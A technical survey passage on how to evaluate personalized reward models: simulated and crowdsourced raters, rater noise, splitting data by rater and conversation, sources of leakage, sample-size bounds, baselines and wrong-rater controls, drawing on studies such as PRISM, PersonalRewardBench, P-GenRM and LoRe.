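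The study compared six ways of producing responses, using GPT-4 and, separately, 24 crowdworkers as judges. GPT-4 ranked Personalized Soups, which merges separately trained models, first with an average win rate of 55.2%. It ranked Prompted-MORL, which trains one model on all the preference combinations, third with 52.5%. The crowdworkers ranked Prompted-MORL first with 58.7% and Personalized Soups second with 55.3%. The gaps are only a few points, so chance may account for some of the reordering. Still, a researcher who relied on GPT-4 would have picked a different method from the one the crowdworkers preferred, even though the preferences were simple and explicit.

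In *FSPO*, Singh, Hsu and colleagues (2025) tried to make simulated raters varied and consistent so that a model trained with them would adapt to real people. They generated 1,500 personas, 30 for each combination of age group, location and gender. To get varied responses, they had language models list several viewpoints on a question and write an answer from each one. A language model then read the persona and chose between two responses twice, with the order reversed the second time. Singh and colleagues discarded pairs where the choice changed with the order, in both training and evaluation.

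Many personas didn't contain enough information to determine which response the rater would prefer. If a persona doesn't mention diet, the rater may be labelled as preferring vegan cake in one comparison and a steakhouse in another. In such cases a language model picked a response at random and added information to the persona to make later judgments consistent with that choice. Singh and colleagues measured the effect by sampling the same choice ten times. The average entropy of the answers, a measure of their unpredictability, fell from 0.64 to 0.13. For a rater who departs from the usual choice at a constant rate, this corresponds to a drop in that rate from 34% to about 3%.

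This removed most of the rater noise but left some of the personas' tastes to chance. Real people's tastes are probably more connected, so that knowing someone's preferences in food helps predict their preferences in travel. In that respect, these personas may be harder to predict than people.

Singh and colleagues also checked how often the personas disagreed and regenerated the data when they disagreed too much, because a model can't apply what it learns from one rater to another if the two have nothing in common. These are sensible ways to make training data, and in a small test real people preferred the trained model's responses about 70% of the time. But when the same simulated raters are used for testing, they are easier to predict than real people because the researchers removed the unclear cases.

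On these raters, the personalized model's responses beat an untuned model's 82.6% of the time. A baseline that Singh and colleagues list only as "IPO", the name of a training method, won 72.4% of the time. The name suggests that this baseline had no information about the rater. If so, about two thirds of the personalized model's improvement over 50% came from something other than personalization.

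### People judging for invented personas

In *PersonaFeedback*, Tao, Zhu and colleagues (2025) had people make the choices instead. They expanded 20 real user profiles into 1,700 personas and selected 200 of them for the benchmark. Language models wrote several answers to each question, some with the persona's details and some without. Nine evaluators then chose the answer that best suited the persona and was most helpful, and the majority's choice became the correct answer. This produced 8,298 test cases.

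Human evaluators prevent a language model from approving its own assumptions about a persona, although language models still wrote the answers. But the evaluators could only guess what an invented person would want, and majority voting keeps the guess that most of them shared. The data can't include a nurse who dislikes bullet points, for example, unless her profile mentions it. Tao and colleagues also dropped pairs of similar answers on which the evaluators had low agreement, so the remaining preferences are ones that most people could infer from a profile.

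The benchmark also has no adaptation set. The model reads the persona directly, because Tao and colleagues wanted to separate using a profile from inferring one. Leading models of early 2025 chose correctly about 80% of the time overall and about 70% on the hardest cases. When the profile was replaced with content that matched the persona's interests, the models did about as well as with no information. So a good score with the profile doesn't show that a model could infer the same preferences from a person's history.

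Verbosity is another shortcut. Tao and colleagues used a reward model to rate how verbose the answers were. On the easiest questions written for particular personas, the correct answer was the more verbose one 84% of the time. Most of the leading models scored about 90% on these questions, only slightly better than they would have by always picking the more verbose answer. On the hardest questions of this kind, verbosity predicted only 61% of the choices.

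### What noise does to the gain

Many simulated raters never contradict themselves, and some disagree with each other about every pair. Both properties help a personalized model. Suppose a held-out rater is one of two personas with opposite tastes. Without noise, a single comparison is enough to identify the persona, as with the two raters that Poddar and colleagues built. Accuracy can then rise from a pooled model's 50% to 100%.

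Now flip 30% of the rater's choices at random. The model's best strategy is to assume the persona that matches most of the adaptation comparisons. With five comparisons, the probability that at least three point to the right persona is

10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 0.7⁵ = 0.84

The test comparisons are noisy too, so even a model that has identified the right persona predicts only 70% of them.

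| Adaptation comparisons | Right persona | Pair accuracy | Personalization gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 58% | 8 points |
| 5 | 84% | 63% | 13 points |
| 11 | 92% | 67% | 17 points |
| Unlimited | 100% | 70% | 20 points |

Noise of 30% may be too pessimistic for clear preferences. At 10%, five comparisons identify the right persona 99% of the time. But real raters agree about many pairs, and those pairs don't help tell them apart. If the two personas disagree on only a quarter of pairs, the model needs about 20 comparisons to get five useful ones. With 30% noise, its gain over a pooled model is then only about 3 points, because both models do equally well on the pairs where the personas agree.

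Noise is easy to add to a simulated rater by having it choose the higher-scoring response with the probability that the Bradley-Terry model gives, instead of every time. Knowing how much noise to add is hard because neither PRISM nor Community Alignment repeated questions by design.

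## Splitting raters, prompts and comparisons

Whether the raters are people or programs, a researcher has to decide which comparisons to train the model on and which to keep for testing. Barreto and colleagues distinguish two abilities that a test might measure. Intra-user generalization is the ability to predict new comparisons by raters who took part in training. Inter-user generalization is the ability to predict comparisons by anyone in the population, including people who took no part. A company with a long record of each customer's choices mostly needs intra-user generalization, while one that wants to serve new customers after a handful of choices needs inter-user generalization.

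A change to the model or its training data can improve predictions for held-out raters and worsen them for training raters, or the reverse. When Barreto and colleagues raised the number of simulated training raters from 20 to 100, their model predicted held-out raters better but tended to predict the training raters worse. They explain that each added training rater is another prediction problem that must be solved with the same shared features. A researcher who tested only on training raters would have concluded that fewer raters were better.

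The first tests of variational preference learning on language-model data were of this kind. As Barreto and colleagues point out, the same four simulated raters supplied both the training and the test comparisons. The model only had to identify which of the four it was dealing with, from two to eight of that rater's comparisons. Later results on new raters are mixed. *LoRe* reports that the method did significantly worse on new raters than on known ones. Cai and colleagues found a much smaller drop on PRISM, from 64.6% to 64.0%, but a pooled reward model did about as well on both groups.

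### Known and new prompts

A model can also be familiar with the prompts. Shenfeld and colleagues therefore divide their data by rater and by prompt at once, which gives four parts:

| | Prompts used in training | New prompts |
|---|---|---|
| **Training raters** | Train: fits the shared reward functions | Validation: tests new comparisons by known raters |
| **New raters** | Calibration: supplies the adaptation sets | Test: tests new raters on new prompts |

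Accuracy on the training part can be misleading because it shows only how well the model fits data it has already seen. In *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026) trained the same reward model on 25 subsets of the data, leaving each comparison out of five of them. On both PRISM and Community Alignment, the model predicted the vast majority of comparisons better after training on them. On PRISM, it learned a comparison especially well when the rater strongly preferred one response, but a strong preference hardly helped it predict comparisons it hadn't seen.

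The other three parts help identify why a model fails. If accuracy is much lower on the test part than on the validation part, the model has trouble with new raters. A researcher can also score some of the calibration comparisons. If accuracy is much higher on those than on the test part, the model has trouble with new prompts.

This design gives the model a slight advantage, because the new raters' adaptation comparisons use prompts from training, while a real new user would bring their own. If the shared functions are more accurate on training prompts, as the memorization results suggest, the weights fitted to a new rater will be more accurate too. Barreto and colleagues' simulated raters gave the model the same advantage, since their adaptation comparisons used training prompts and only their test comparisons used new ones.

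The calibration part would be empty on PRISM because almost every prompt has only one rater. Both the adaptation set and the test comparisons would then have to come from the held-out rater's own conversations.

### Testing one held-out rater

For data like PRISM, the procedure is as follows:

1. Train the shared part of the model on the training raters, then freeze it.
2. Set aside some of the held-out rater's conversations for testing.
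3. Draw n comparisons from the rater's other conversations and fit the rater's weights to them. For other methods, compute the latent vector or write the prompt.
4. Score the test comparisons.
5. Repeat with other draws and other test conversations, and average the results.
6. Do this for several values of n, starting at zero, and plot accuracy against n.

For example, a rater might have five conversations. In each opening turn, the rater scores four responses, and the researcher pairs the highest-rated one with each of the other three. Each later turn has two responses and gives one comparison.

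| Conversation | Opening turn | Later turns | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| 5 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| All | 15 | 7 | 22 |

Suppose the researcher tests on conversations 2 and 5, which gives 8 test comparisons and leaves 14 for adaptation. The researcher fits the model to 0, 1, 3, 5 and 10 of the 14 and always scores it on the same 8, so the curve can't rise just because the test became easier. The researcher could pick two test conversations out of five in ten ways, and each leaves at least 11 comparisons for adaptation, so all ten splits can use the same values of n. With 8 test comparisons, one extra correct prediction raises accuracy by 12.5 percentage points. The curve for a single rater is therefore very jagged, and only the average over many raters is informative.

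Testing with zero comparisons from the rater matters because a personalized model can beat a pooled one without any data on that rater. Suppose a pooled model scores 62%, and a personalized model scores 66% with no comparisons from the rater and 67% with ten. The personalized model gains 5 points over the pooled one, but 4 of them come from a better shared model and only 1 from the rater's own choices.

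The low end of the curve also shows whether adaptation makes predictions worse. Raj corrects for each rater's use of the rating scale by combining that rater's own pattern with the average one. With no ratings from a person, the correction is just the average one. With about three ratings, the combined correction predicted ratings worse than the average correction did, and from five onwards it predicted them better. Fitting each person separately, without the average, took 20 ratings to match the average correction. Reporting only the results for 20 or more ratings would hide the worse predictions at about three.

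Curves from different studies are hard to compare if the researchers chose the adaptation comparisons differently. Shenfeld and colleagues select the questions whose answers their model predicts with the least certainty. With 15 such questions, the model did as well as with more than 40 random ones. In PRISM, the participants have already asked their questions, so researchers can only select from those.

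### Why conversations have to stay together

Dividing the 22 comparisons at random, with 14 for adaptation and 8 for testing, would be simpler, but it would usually put comparisons from the same turn or conversation in both sets. For a test comparison from an opening turn, there is a 90% chance that the adaptation set contains at least one of the other two comparisons from that turn. The chance that it contains another comparison from the same conversation is about 98%, averaged over all test comparisons.

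Comparisons from the same turn share responses. If the adaptation set shows that response A beat B and C, a model can predict that A will beat D by giving a high score to anything that resembles A, without learning why the rater liked A. Using all six pairs from four responses makes this worse. *P-GenRM* (2026) drops pairs whose ratings differ by less than 10%, but the remaining pairs can still share responses.

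Turns in the same conversation also share a topic. Suppose someone asks for dinner ideas and prefers the vegetarian ones. A model that learns this preference from one turn will do well on the others, and it has learned something true about the person. But it may be no better at predicting which answer about taxes they'd prefer, and a random split would do little to reveal that.

In PRISM, the text of a later turn includes the response that won the opening turn. If the later turn is in the adaptation set and the opening turn is in the test set, a model that is given the adaptation comparisons in its prompt could find the right answer there.

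Keeping whole conversations together solves the first and last of these problems and reduces the other. *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards* (2026), which trains models to write a user's next message, does this with PRISM. It holds out 128 of 1,288 users, reserves two to four conversations from each user as history, and takes the messages to predict from the rest. Prediction can still be easier when a rater returns to the same topic in several conversations, so it's also worth checking accuracy on test conversations whose topic is new for that rater.

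Another option is to adapt the model on a person's earlier choices and test it on later ones, as in real use. In a small study with volunteers, Shenfeld and colleagues used the first 15 choices for adaptation and the last 15 for testing, without telling the volunteers. When Raj switched from random splits to a split by time, the reduction in rating error went from 8.6% to 7.6%, a difference within the range of chance. The random splits therefore seem to have inflated that result little. But a person's use of a rating scale probably depends less on the topic than their taste in answers does, so a model of taste could lose more under a split by time.

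### Other ways for test information to leak

Data leaks most directly when the shared part of a model is trained on the test raters' own comparisons. Raj trained a pooled reward model on 1,113 PRISM participants, and it predicted 64.0% of the choices of 278 others. The same model scored 68.3% on comparisons from the full group, most of whom had supplied its training data. The two sets of comparisons may also differ in other ways, but the gap of about 4 points is larger than many of the gains that researchers report on PRISM. A personalized model tested on raters from its training data could therefore seem to beat a pooled model tested on new raters, even if it did no personalizing.

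Tuning on the test raters is harder to spot. Researchers have to choose the number of features, the learning rate and when to stop training. Suppose they try ten equally good settings on the test raters, and each measured accuracy has an independent chance error of about 1 point. The highest-scoring setting will look about 1.5 points better than it is. A third group of raters, used only for tuning, avoids this. When a study divides its raters into two halves, this group has to be taken from the training half.

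The same prompts can appear in both the training and test sets even when the raters are split. If ten people judged the same responses in Community Alignment and nine of them are in the training set, the model may have memorized which response most of them liked. This also helps a pooled model, so it won't necessarily inflate the personalization gain, but the result no longer applies to new prompts. It is safest to hold out such prompts together with the raters.

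Written profiles can leak test information in a similar way. If a language model writes a rater's profile from all of the rater's conversations, the profile may mention preferences that appear only in the test conversations. The profile has to come from the adaptation set alone, or from information the rater gave beforehand, such as answers to PRISM's opening survey.

Even a careful split by rater leaves responses from the same 21 language models in both the training and test data of PRISM. Verhoeven and colleagues found that which language model wrote a response had the strongest influence on what their reward model memorized. A personalized reward model might learn that a rater likes one language model's style, which is a real preference but may not help predict how they would rate a newer model's responses. Holding out a few of the language models would test this.

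The raters may also resemble each other more than future users will. In Community Alignment, the reward model did much worse on unseen comparisons from people with at most a secondary education. Nearly all of these people were recruited in a second round that aimed to include more of them. A random split puts people from both rounds in the training set, so training on the first round and testing on the second would better show how the model handles a new kind of user.

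### Meta Reward Modeling

Cai and colleagues use a split by rater to test Meta Reward Modeling, a method from January 2026. Like several earlier methods, it scores a response with a weighted sum of shared reward functions, in this case only two. Unlike them, it simulates adapting to a new rater during training. For each training rater, it starts from a common set of weights and adjusts them once, using 10% of that rater's training comparisons. It then changes the common weights and the shared functions so that the adjusted weights better predict the other 90%. Raters whose choices the model predicts badly count for more in training. A new rater's weights also start from the common set.

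They randomly split 1,287 PRISM participants into equal groups of seen and unseen raters, and split the 40 Reddit TL;DR raters the same way. They also halved each person's data, using one half for training or adaptation and the other for testing. On PRISM, adaptation used all of the first half, about three conversations. On TL;DR, adaptation used 50 comparisons, and training used 100 or 150 from each seen rater. The table gives the average accuracy on unseen raters over 20 random splits.

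| Model | PRISM | TL;DR (100) | TL;DR (150) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled reward model | 64.2% | 67.8% | 68.2% |
| Variational preference learning | 64.0% | 67.7% | 67.9% |
| *LoRe* | 63.1% | 68.6% | 68.8% |
| Meta Reward Modeling, older embeddings | 64.9% | 69.0% | 69.5% |
| Meta Reward Modeling, newer embeddings | 65.2% | 69.6% | 69.8% |

The embeddings are numerical summaries of each prompt and response, taken from an existing reward model. Most of the baselines, apparently including the pooled model, use the older embeddings, so the fair comparison is with the fourth row, where the gain is 0.7 points on PRISM and 1.2 or 1.3 on TL;DR. The larger gains in the last row partly reflect better embeddings, and Cai and colleagues mark only these gains as statistically significant.

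It isn't clear how much of even the smaller gain comes from personalization. When Cai and colleagues removed the rehearsal, accuracy on PRISM fell to 63.1%, below the pooled model. Removing the extra attention to difficult raters lowered accuracy by only 0.4 points. So the advantage depends mostly on the rehearsed training, which produces a starting point that all raters share. A better starting point would raise accuracy even if the model ignored the new rater's choices. Cai and colleagues report that their method's lead was especially clear with very few adaptation comparisons, which either a better starting point or faster adaptation could explain. Accuracy at zero comparisons would help distinguish the two, but the main results include accuracy only after adaptation.

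A small gap between seen and unseen raters is also not enough to show that personalization generalizes, because a model that has learned little about its training raters as individuals will score about as well on new ones. On PRISM, the method with older embeddings scored 64.8% on seen raters and 64.9% on unseen ones, but the pooled model had almost no gap either.

### How many raters a study needs

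With only 20 held-out raters in each TL;DR split, chance could account for much of a 1-point gain. A bound that Barreto and colleagues prove explains why thousands of comparisons from each rater don't fix this. Suppose m raters each supply n comparisons. For a fixed model, the bound limits the gap between its average loss on this data and its expected loss over the whole population:

gap ≤ (1/3m) × [g + √(g² + 18gm(W/n + B))]

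The loss measures how badly the model predicts a choice, on a scale from 0 to 1. W is the variance of the loss among one rater's comparisons, averaged over raters. B is the variance of the raters' average losses. The bound holds with probability at least 1 − δ, where g = ln(2/δ).

Only W is divided by n, so as the number of comparisons per rater grows, W/n shrinks toward zero but B stays, and the bound levels off. Adding raters brings the bound toward zero, roughly in proportion to 1/√m. More raters are needed because a thousand comparisons from one person show precisely how well the model serves that person, but not how well it will serve the next one.

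Barreto and colleagues focus mainly on training and extend the result to models chosen by fitting the data, where the bound is looser for more flexible models. But the version for a fixed model suits a test set well, because the shared part is fixed before testing. The same variances give the typical chance error in a measured average accuracy, √((W/n + B)/m). If a model's average accuracy is 70% and its true accuracy for individual raters has a standard deviation of 10 points, then B = 0.01 and W = 0.20.

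| Test raters | 4 comparisons each | 2,000 comparisons each |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 11.0 points | 4.5 points |
| 20 | 5.5 points | 2.2 points |
| 40 | 3.9 points | 1.6 points |
| 640 | 1.0 point | 0.4 points |

A test with 640 raters and 4 comparisons each, like those on PRISM, uses 2,560 comparisons and has a typical error of 1 point. The typical error is more than twice as large in a test with 20 raters and 2,000 comparisons each, like those on TL;DR, even though that test uses 40,000 comparisons.

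A personalization gain is usually less uncertain than either model's accuracy, because both models are tested on the same raters and an easy rater raises both scores. But the gain varies from rater to rater. If its standard deviation between raters is 5 points, the typical error in the average gain is 2.2 points with five raters, 1.1 with 20 and 0.8 with 40. Meta Reward Modeling's 1.2-point gain on TL;DR would be at most 1.5 times the typical error, even if we count all 40 raters who took turns being held out.

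For a fixed total number of comparisons, the bound is lowest when every comparison comes from a different rater. But with only one comparison per rater, a model can't learn how a person's earlier choices predict later ones, and a researcher can't both adapt to a rater and test the result. A practical design therefore recruits as many people as possible while asking each for enough comparisons to fill an adaptation set and a small test set. Barreto and colleagues found that more training raters improved accuracy on new ones, but they kept the number of comparisons per rater roughly constant, so the total amount of training also grew. Their experiment therefore doesn't show how much it helps to spread a fixed number of comparisons across more raters.

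Researchers can create as many simulated raters as they like, but adding more reduces the error only for the population that the simulation defines. For example, testing on thousands of PersonalLLM's simulated users gives a precise estimate for mixtures of its ten reward models but doesn't reduce the uncertainty about real people.

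## Baselines and control comparisons

A personalized model can appear to improve predictions simply because the baseline is weak. In *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026) adapted a model to 60 held-out raters from Community Alignment, using ten comparisons from each. The adapted model predicted 65.5% of the raters' other choices, 1.7 points more than a general-purpose reward model (63.8%). But a version that had learned only what the training raters had in common, and used no data from the held-out raters, scored 66.6%, about a point higher than the adapted model.

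### What each baseline rules out

A gain can have several explanations besides the rater's own taste, and each baseline tests one of them.

| Baseline | Explanation it tests |
|---|---|
| Pooled reward model with the same data and backbone | The model has learned what this dataset's raters like in general |
| Pooled model with its last layer refitted to each rater | Any simple adjustment to the rater would do as well |
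| Separate model for each rater | The rater's own comparisons are enough, without other raters' data |
| Prompted language model with no history | A language model's ordinary judgment already predicts the choice |
| Demographics only | Knowing the rater's group is enough |
| Length-only rule | Raters mostly pick the longer response |

The most important baseline is a pooled model that differs from the personalized model only in having no information about the rater. Both models need the same training data because raters in a dataset share some tastes. Kirk and colleagues cite evidence that Reddit users like informal responses while PRISM participants dislike them, and any model trained on PRISM can learn that dislike. Both also need the same backbone, the language model from which researchers build the reward model. Raj's pooled model predicted held-out PRISM raters' choices about 3 points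 better with a 7-billion-parameter backbone than with a half-billion-parameter one. That gain is several times the 0.7 points by which Cai and colleagues' personalized model beat their pooled model on PRISM with the same embeddings.

The last layer of a reward model turns its internal summary of a response into a score. Refitting this layer to each rater takes little compute and needs no special training. Barreto and colleagues did this with a pooled model, but its predictions did not improve, probably because pooled training mostly keeps the features that raters agree on. If a method beats the pooled model but only matches the refitted one, it has gained nothing from its own way of learning features.

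A separate model for each rater is a much easier baseline to beat than a pooled model. Shenfeld and colleagues found that separate models did poorly when trained on only a few answers each. With fewer than ten answers per rater, their method improved on a pooled model by 10–15% on a measure of how well scores separate chosen from rejected responses, using choices simulated by GPT-4o. Beating separate models shows that sharing data across raters helps, but it doesn't show that a method improves on a pooled model, which also shares data.

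Researchers can build a no-history baseline by hiding histories at test time from a model trained with them, or by training another model without them. Romanova and colleagues did both in their news-sorting study. Accuracy was 79.4% with the reader's own history, 74.5% when they hid it from the same model, and 77.1% for the model trained without histories. The history therefore seems to add 4.8 points by the first comparison and 2.3 by the second. The smaller figure is the better estimate, because a model always trained with a history hasn't learned to predict without one.

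A prompted language model has not been trained on the dataset, so examples in its prompt can help by showing what raters in that dataset generally like. Another rater's choices might show this just as well as the target rater's own.

Demographics make a weak baseline because they add little to predictions of individual choices. Ryan and colleagues gave language models the PRISM participants' demographic details and asked them to predict choices. The details raised accuracy by 3.3 points for a 3-billion-parameter model and 1.3 points for an 8-billion one, but lowered it by 0.5 points for a 70-billion one. In a small experiment with OpenAI's o3 model, *P-GenRM* reports 62.4% accuracy with no personal information, 63.3% with demographics and 64.2% with the participant's own statement of how an AI should behave. Raj looked for demographic patterns in how people use the rating scale. Only gender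 had a reliable effect, and it explained 1.8% of the variation in how generously people rate. This result is about how people use the scale rather than what they prefer, but it also suggests that demographic groups are a poor substitute for individuals.

The length-only rule always picks the longer response. On 66,540 pairs from Community Alignment, Eldagla and colleagues found that this rule was right 50.8% of the time when they measured length in words and 49.6% when they measured it in characters. A shared preference for longer responses therefore can't explain a gain on that dataset, but it could explain one on other datasets. *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning* (2025) reports that an ordinary reward model's scores correlate strongly with response length.

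A personal version of the length rule would also be worth testing. It would use each rater's adaptation set to fit a single number for how much that rater likes long responses. If it did as well as the full model, the full model's gain would still come from personalization, but the model would have learned only each rater's preference about length.

### PersonalRewardBench

Ryan and colleagues built PersonalRewardBench from Chatbot Arena and PRISM conversations to compare personalized reward models on real people's preferences. For PRISM, they paired all the responses a participant rated in the same turn and dropped pairs whose ratings differed by less than 10%. They then applied three filters to both datasets.

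Ryan and colleagues' first filter kept people with at least five pairs of responses. The second used GPT-4o-mini to judge whether reasonable people could disagree about which response was better. For example, requests to sort a list of numbers failed this test, while requests to explain gravity to a five-year-old passed. The model's judgments matched the researchers' labels 83% of the time. The third filter had five language models judge each pair twice, with the responses in both orders, and removed the pairs on which all the models agreed.

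| After filtering for | Arena users | Arena pairs | PRISM users | PRISM pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least five pairs | 1,004 | 10,092 | 1,294 | 52,580 |
| Room for disagreement | 353 | 3,927 | 734 | 26,663 |
| Disagreement among judges | 131 | 1,338 | 720 | 16,705 |

The final benchmark has 131 Arena users, out of an original 13,383, and 723 PRISM users, three more than this count.

The third filter removes obvious choices, such as a sensible answer paired with nonsense. It also removes cases where a person chose what every judge rejected, which Ryan and colleagues regard as likely mistakes or mischief. Some of them must be, but a person with unusual tastes will often choose what the judges reject, and those choices are where a personalized model could help most.

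The filter also lowers the scores of prompted language models, because it removes the pairs that are easy for them. Llama 3.3 70B was one of the five judges and later scored only 54.4% on the PRISM part of the benchmark without personal information. The filter lowers the score of a reward model trained on people's choices by less, since that model was not used to choose the pairs. The gap between prompted and trained models is therefore probably wider on this benchmark than on unfiltered data.

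The benchmark assigns about 40% of users to training, 10% to validation and 50% to testing. It then splits each user's data by time, with the first 70% available for adaptation (including 20% for checking the result) and the last 30% used for scoring. This leaves about two of a typical Arena user's seven pairs for scoring, and about seven of a typical PRISM user's 22.

Ryan and colleagues also tested SynthesizeMe, their method of prompting with a generated persona and selected examples, against variational preference learning and two other earlier methods. Group Preference Optimization trains a small network to predict a rater's new comparisons from earlier ones. PAL, short for Pluralistic Alignment Framework, treats each rater as a mixture of a few typical raters, two in this test. The table shows the results with Llama 3.1 8B as the backbone.

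| Model | PRISM | Chatbot Arena |
|---|---|---|
| Prompted, no history | 52.8% | 53.7% |
| Prompted, demographics | 54.1% | – |
| Prompted, SynthesizeMe | 55.2% | 61.6% |
| PAL | 54.2% | 56.7% |
| Group Preference Optimization | 56.5% | 56.7% |
| Variational preference learning | 58.2% | 54.9% |
| Pooled reward model | 64.3% | 68.3% |
| Pooled model with personas | 63.1% | 67.3% |
| Pooled model with personas and examples | 62.7% | 69.7% |

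SynthesizeMe raised the accuracy of prompted models in 12 of 14 further tests with other families of language models. The two exceptions were Gemini 2.5 models on Chatbot Arena, and Ryan and colleagues suspect that these models may have been trained on the Arena data. All of these gains are over a prompted model given no history, so they don't show whether the examples taught the model about the specific rater or about raters in general.

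The pooled model beat every earlier personalized method by at least 6 points on PRISM and 11 on Arena. Adding personas to it changed accuracy by less than the uncertainty on PRISM (about 1.7 points either way) and by much less than the uncertainty on Arena (over 5 points). With a 70-billion-parameter backbone, personas raised accuracy by 0.5 points on PRISM and 0.7 on Arena, which is also within the uncertainty.

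### Whether the pooled model had an advantage

The pooled model had far more training data than the three earlier methods, so these results don't show that those methods are worse than no personalization. Ryan and colleagues trained the pooled model on unfiltered data, reasoning that it doesn't need several comparisons from each person. This gave it 43,532 comparisons from PRISM and 23,025 from Chatbot Arena.

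The personalized methods apparently learned from the filtered data. If the 280 PRISM training users had a typical number of pairs, they supplied about 6,500, roughly a seventh as many as the pooled model had. The 23 Arena training users would have supplied only about 240, or a hundredth as many. A personalized method could do badly on Arena simply because 23 users are too few for it to learn how tastes vary.

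The pooled model's training data included the test users' adaptation comparisons, without identifying who made them, so these users were not entirely new to the model. The personalized methods received the same comparisons during the test, with the users identified, so the pooled model had no extra information about the test users from this source. Training on their topics and some of the responses they saw could still have helped it. This advantage is probably smaller than the 4-point gap between Raj's results on new raters and on a group made up mostly of training raters, because Ryan and colleagues kept the test comparisons out of training.

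A fairer test would train both kinds of model on the same comparisons from the same people and exclude the test users from training entirely. The closest comparison in the study is between the pooled model with personas and the same model without them. Both versions used the same training data, and the personas made no clear difference. This test is still imperfect because about 40% of the PRISM training comparisons came from raters who had supplied too little data for a persona. The filtered data may also leave little room for personalization to improve results.

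### Later results on the benchmark

*P-GenRM* reports a clearer gain. For each new pair of responses, its model reads three of the rater's earlier choices, writes a description of the rater and a weighted list of criteria, and scores both responses against the list. The model first learned to imitate o3's evaluations. Reinforcement learning then rewarded it for predicting choices correctly and for covering preferences the rater had stated or a language model had inferred. The last training stage focused on difficult pairs.

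At test time, the model can also write several evaluations and average their scores. Some of these evaluations can use the choices of similar raters instead. The table gives the results with an 8-billion-parameter backbone.

| Model | PRISM | Chatbot Arena |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled reward model | 63.3% | 67.2% |
| Pooled model with SynthesizeMe | 62.8% | 69.8% |
| *P-GenRM*, one evaluation | 65.3% | 72.7% |
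| *P-GenRM*, 32 evaluations | 67.7% | 75.6% |
| *P-GenRM*, 16 evaluations and 8 from similar raters | 68.1% | 75.9% |
| *P-GenRM*, only 8 from similar raters | 57.7% | 66.9% |

With one evaluation, the gain over the pooled model is 2 points on PRISM and 5.5 on Arena. With a 70-billion-parameter backbone, the gain is 2.8 points on PRISM and 2.3 on Arena. The pooled model was again trained on the unfiltered data, so a lack of training data can't explain why it performed worse.

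Averaging many evaluations adds another 2 or 3 points. But averaging reduces random error in any model that writes out its reasoning, whether or not it is given information about the rater, and the pooled model's scores were not averaged. So the gain from a single evaluation is the better measure of personalization.

Even that gain could come from something other than personalization, because the personalized model reasons in writing and has learned from o3, a much stronger model, while the pooled model produces a score directly. The comparison lacks a baseline model trained the same way but without anyone's history.

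The number of earlier choices made a large difference. On Chatbot Arena, accuracy was 59.8% with one earlier choice, 64.6% with two, 72.7% with three and 72.5% with four. With one, the model was 7 points less accurate than the pooled model. We would expect accuracy to depend strongly on the history if the model personalizes, although it is odd that the third choice added 8 points and the fourth added nothing. Each figure comes from a separately trained model and few test comparisons.

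Other results are hard to compare with these. Cai and colleagues used their own split of PRISM. Despite its name, *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) is a different benchmark, in which the chosen response follows a list of criteria for a particular user and the rejected one violates them.

### The wrong-rater control

A wrong-rater control keeps the model and the test comparisons the same and changes only whose choices the model adapts to. The procedure is as follows:

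1. Train the shared part of the model and freeze it.
2. Adapt it to a held-out rater and score that rater's test comparisons.
3. Adapt it to the same number of comparisons from another held-out rater, and score the first rater's test comparisons again.
4. Repeat step 3 with several other raters and average the results.
5. Score the same test comparisons with no adaptation at all.

Suppose there are three held-out raters with 20 test comparisons each. The table shows how many the model predicts correctly.

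| Test comparisons from | Adapted to Ana | Adapted to Ben | Adapted to Chloe | No adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | **15** | 11 | 13 | 13 |
| Ben | 10 | **14** | 12 | 13 |
| Chloe | 12 | 13 | **16** | 14 |

The model gets 45 of 60 correct (75%) when adapted to the right rater's history, 40 of 60 (67%) with no adaptation, and 71 of 120 (59%) when adapted to the wrong rater's history. The 16-point difference between the right and wrong histories shows that the model uses the history, but it overstates the benefit of personalization. The right history improves accuracy by 8 points over no adaptation, and the rest of the difference comes from the wrong history lowering accuracy. A real test would need hundreds of raters to measure differences of this size reliably.

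Romanova and colleagues' results show the same pattern. Most of the 10.1-point drop with a random reader's history occurred because the wrong history made the model less accurate than having no history. With such a history, the model scored 69.2%, about 8 points below the model trained without histories. In a small movie-tagging experiment, by contrast, other people's histories worked as well as the person's own. Both raised accuracy by about 5 points over hiding the history, so a comparison only with hidden histories would have made this look like successful personalization. The experiment was a single training run and didn't include a model trained without histories.

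*P-GenRM* includes something close to a wrong-rater control. When the model scored responses using only the choices of eight similar raters, its accuracy on PRISM fell from 65.3% to 57.7%, even though it averaged eight evaluations instead of using one. This is fairly good evidence that the model uses the rater's own choices. Again, most of the drop comes from the harm done by other raters' choices, not from losing the benefit of the rater's own, since 57.7% is well below the pooled model's 63.3%. It also isn't clear whether the rater's own three choices could come from earlier turns of the conversation under test. If they could, they would be more useful than other raters' choices for reasons that have little to do with taste.

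As a control, Eldagla and colleagues compared adapting a reward model to the right rater with adapting it to the wrong one. Their method gives each rater a set of weights, part shared by all raters and part individual, and applies them to fixed numerical summaries of the responses, taken from an existing reward model. Adapting to the right rater did better by 40 points on simulated raters with planted tastes, but the difference was about zero on PRISM and Community Alignment.

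Neither removing the penalty that keeps the personal weights small nor restricting the test to the 37 raters with at least 250 comparisons revealed a personal effect on Community Alignment. For the 60 held-out raters, adaptation was no better with 50 comparisons than with none.

Eldagla and colleagues tested whether the method can find personal tastes in data of this kind by planting opposite tastes in two groups of PRISM raters, which they did by altering the numerical summaries of the responses. With 15 comparisons per rater, accuracy rose from 54% to 83%. The method can therefore find a strong taste with about as much data as PRISM provides, but it could still miss a weaker one. The summaries are another possible weakness because they come from a reward model trained on pooled preferences. That model may have discarded the features on which people differ, as in Barreto and colleagues'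 test with a refitted last layer.

The same study probably explains the surprisingly large gain that *LoRe* reported on PRISM. Eldagla and colleagues found that *LoRe*'s released code stored each chosen response as plain text but each rejected response as a list, in brackets and quotation marks. A model could therefore identify the rejected response by its brackets. When they fixed this, accuracy fell from about 98% to 59%, no better than the original reward model. They report that the *LoRe* team attributed the discrepancy in accuracy to this fault in private correspondence. A wrong-rater control would have exposed the fault, because the brackets mark the rejected response no matter whose choices the model adapts to.

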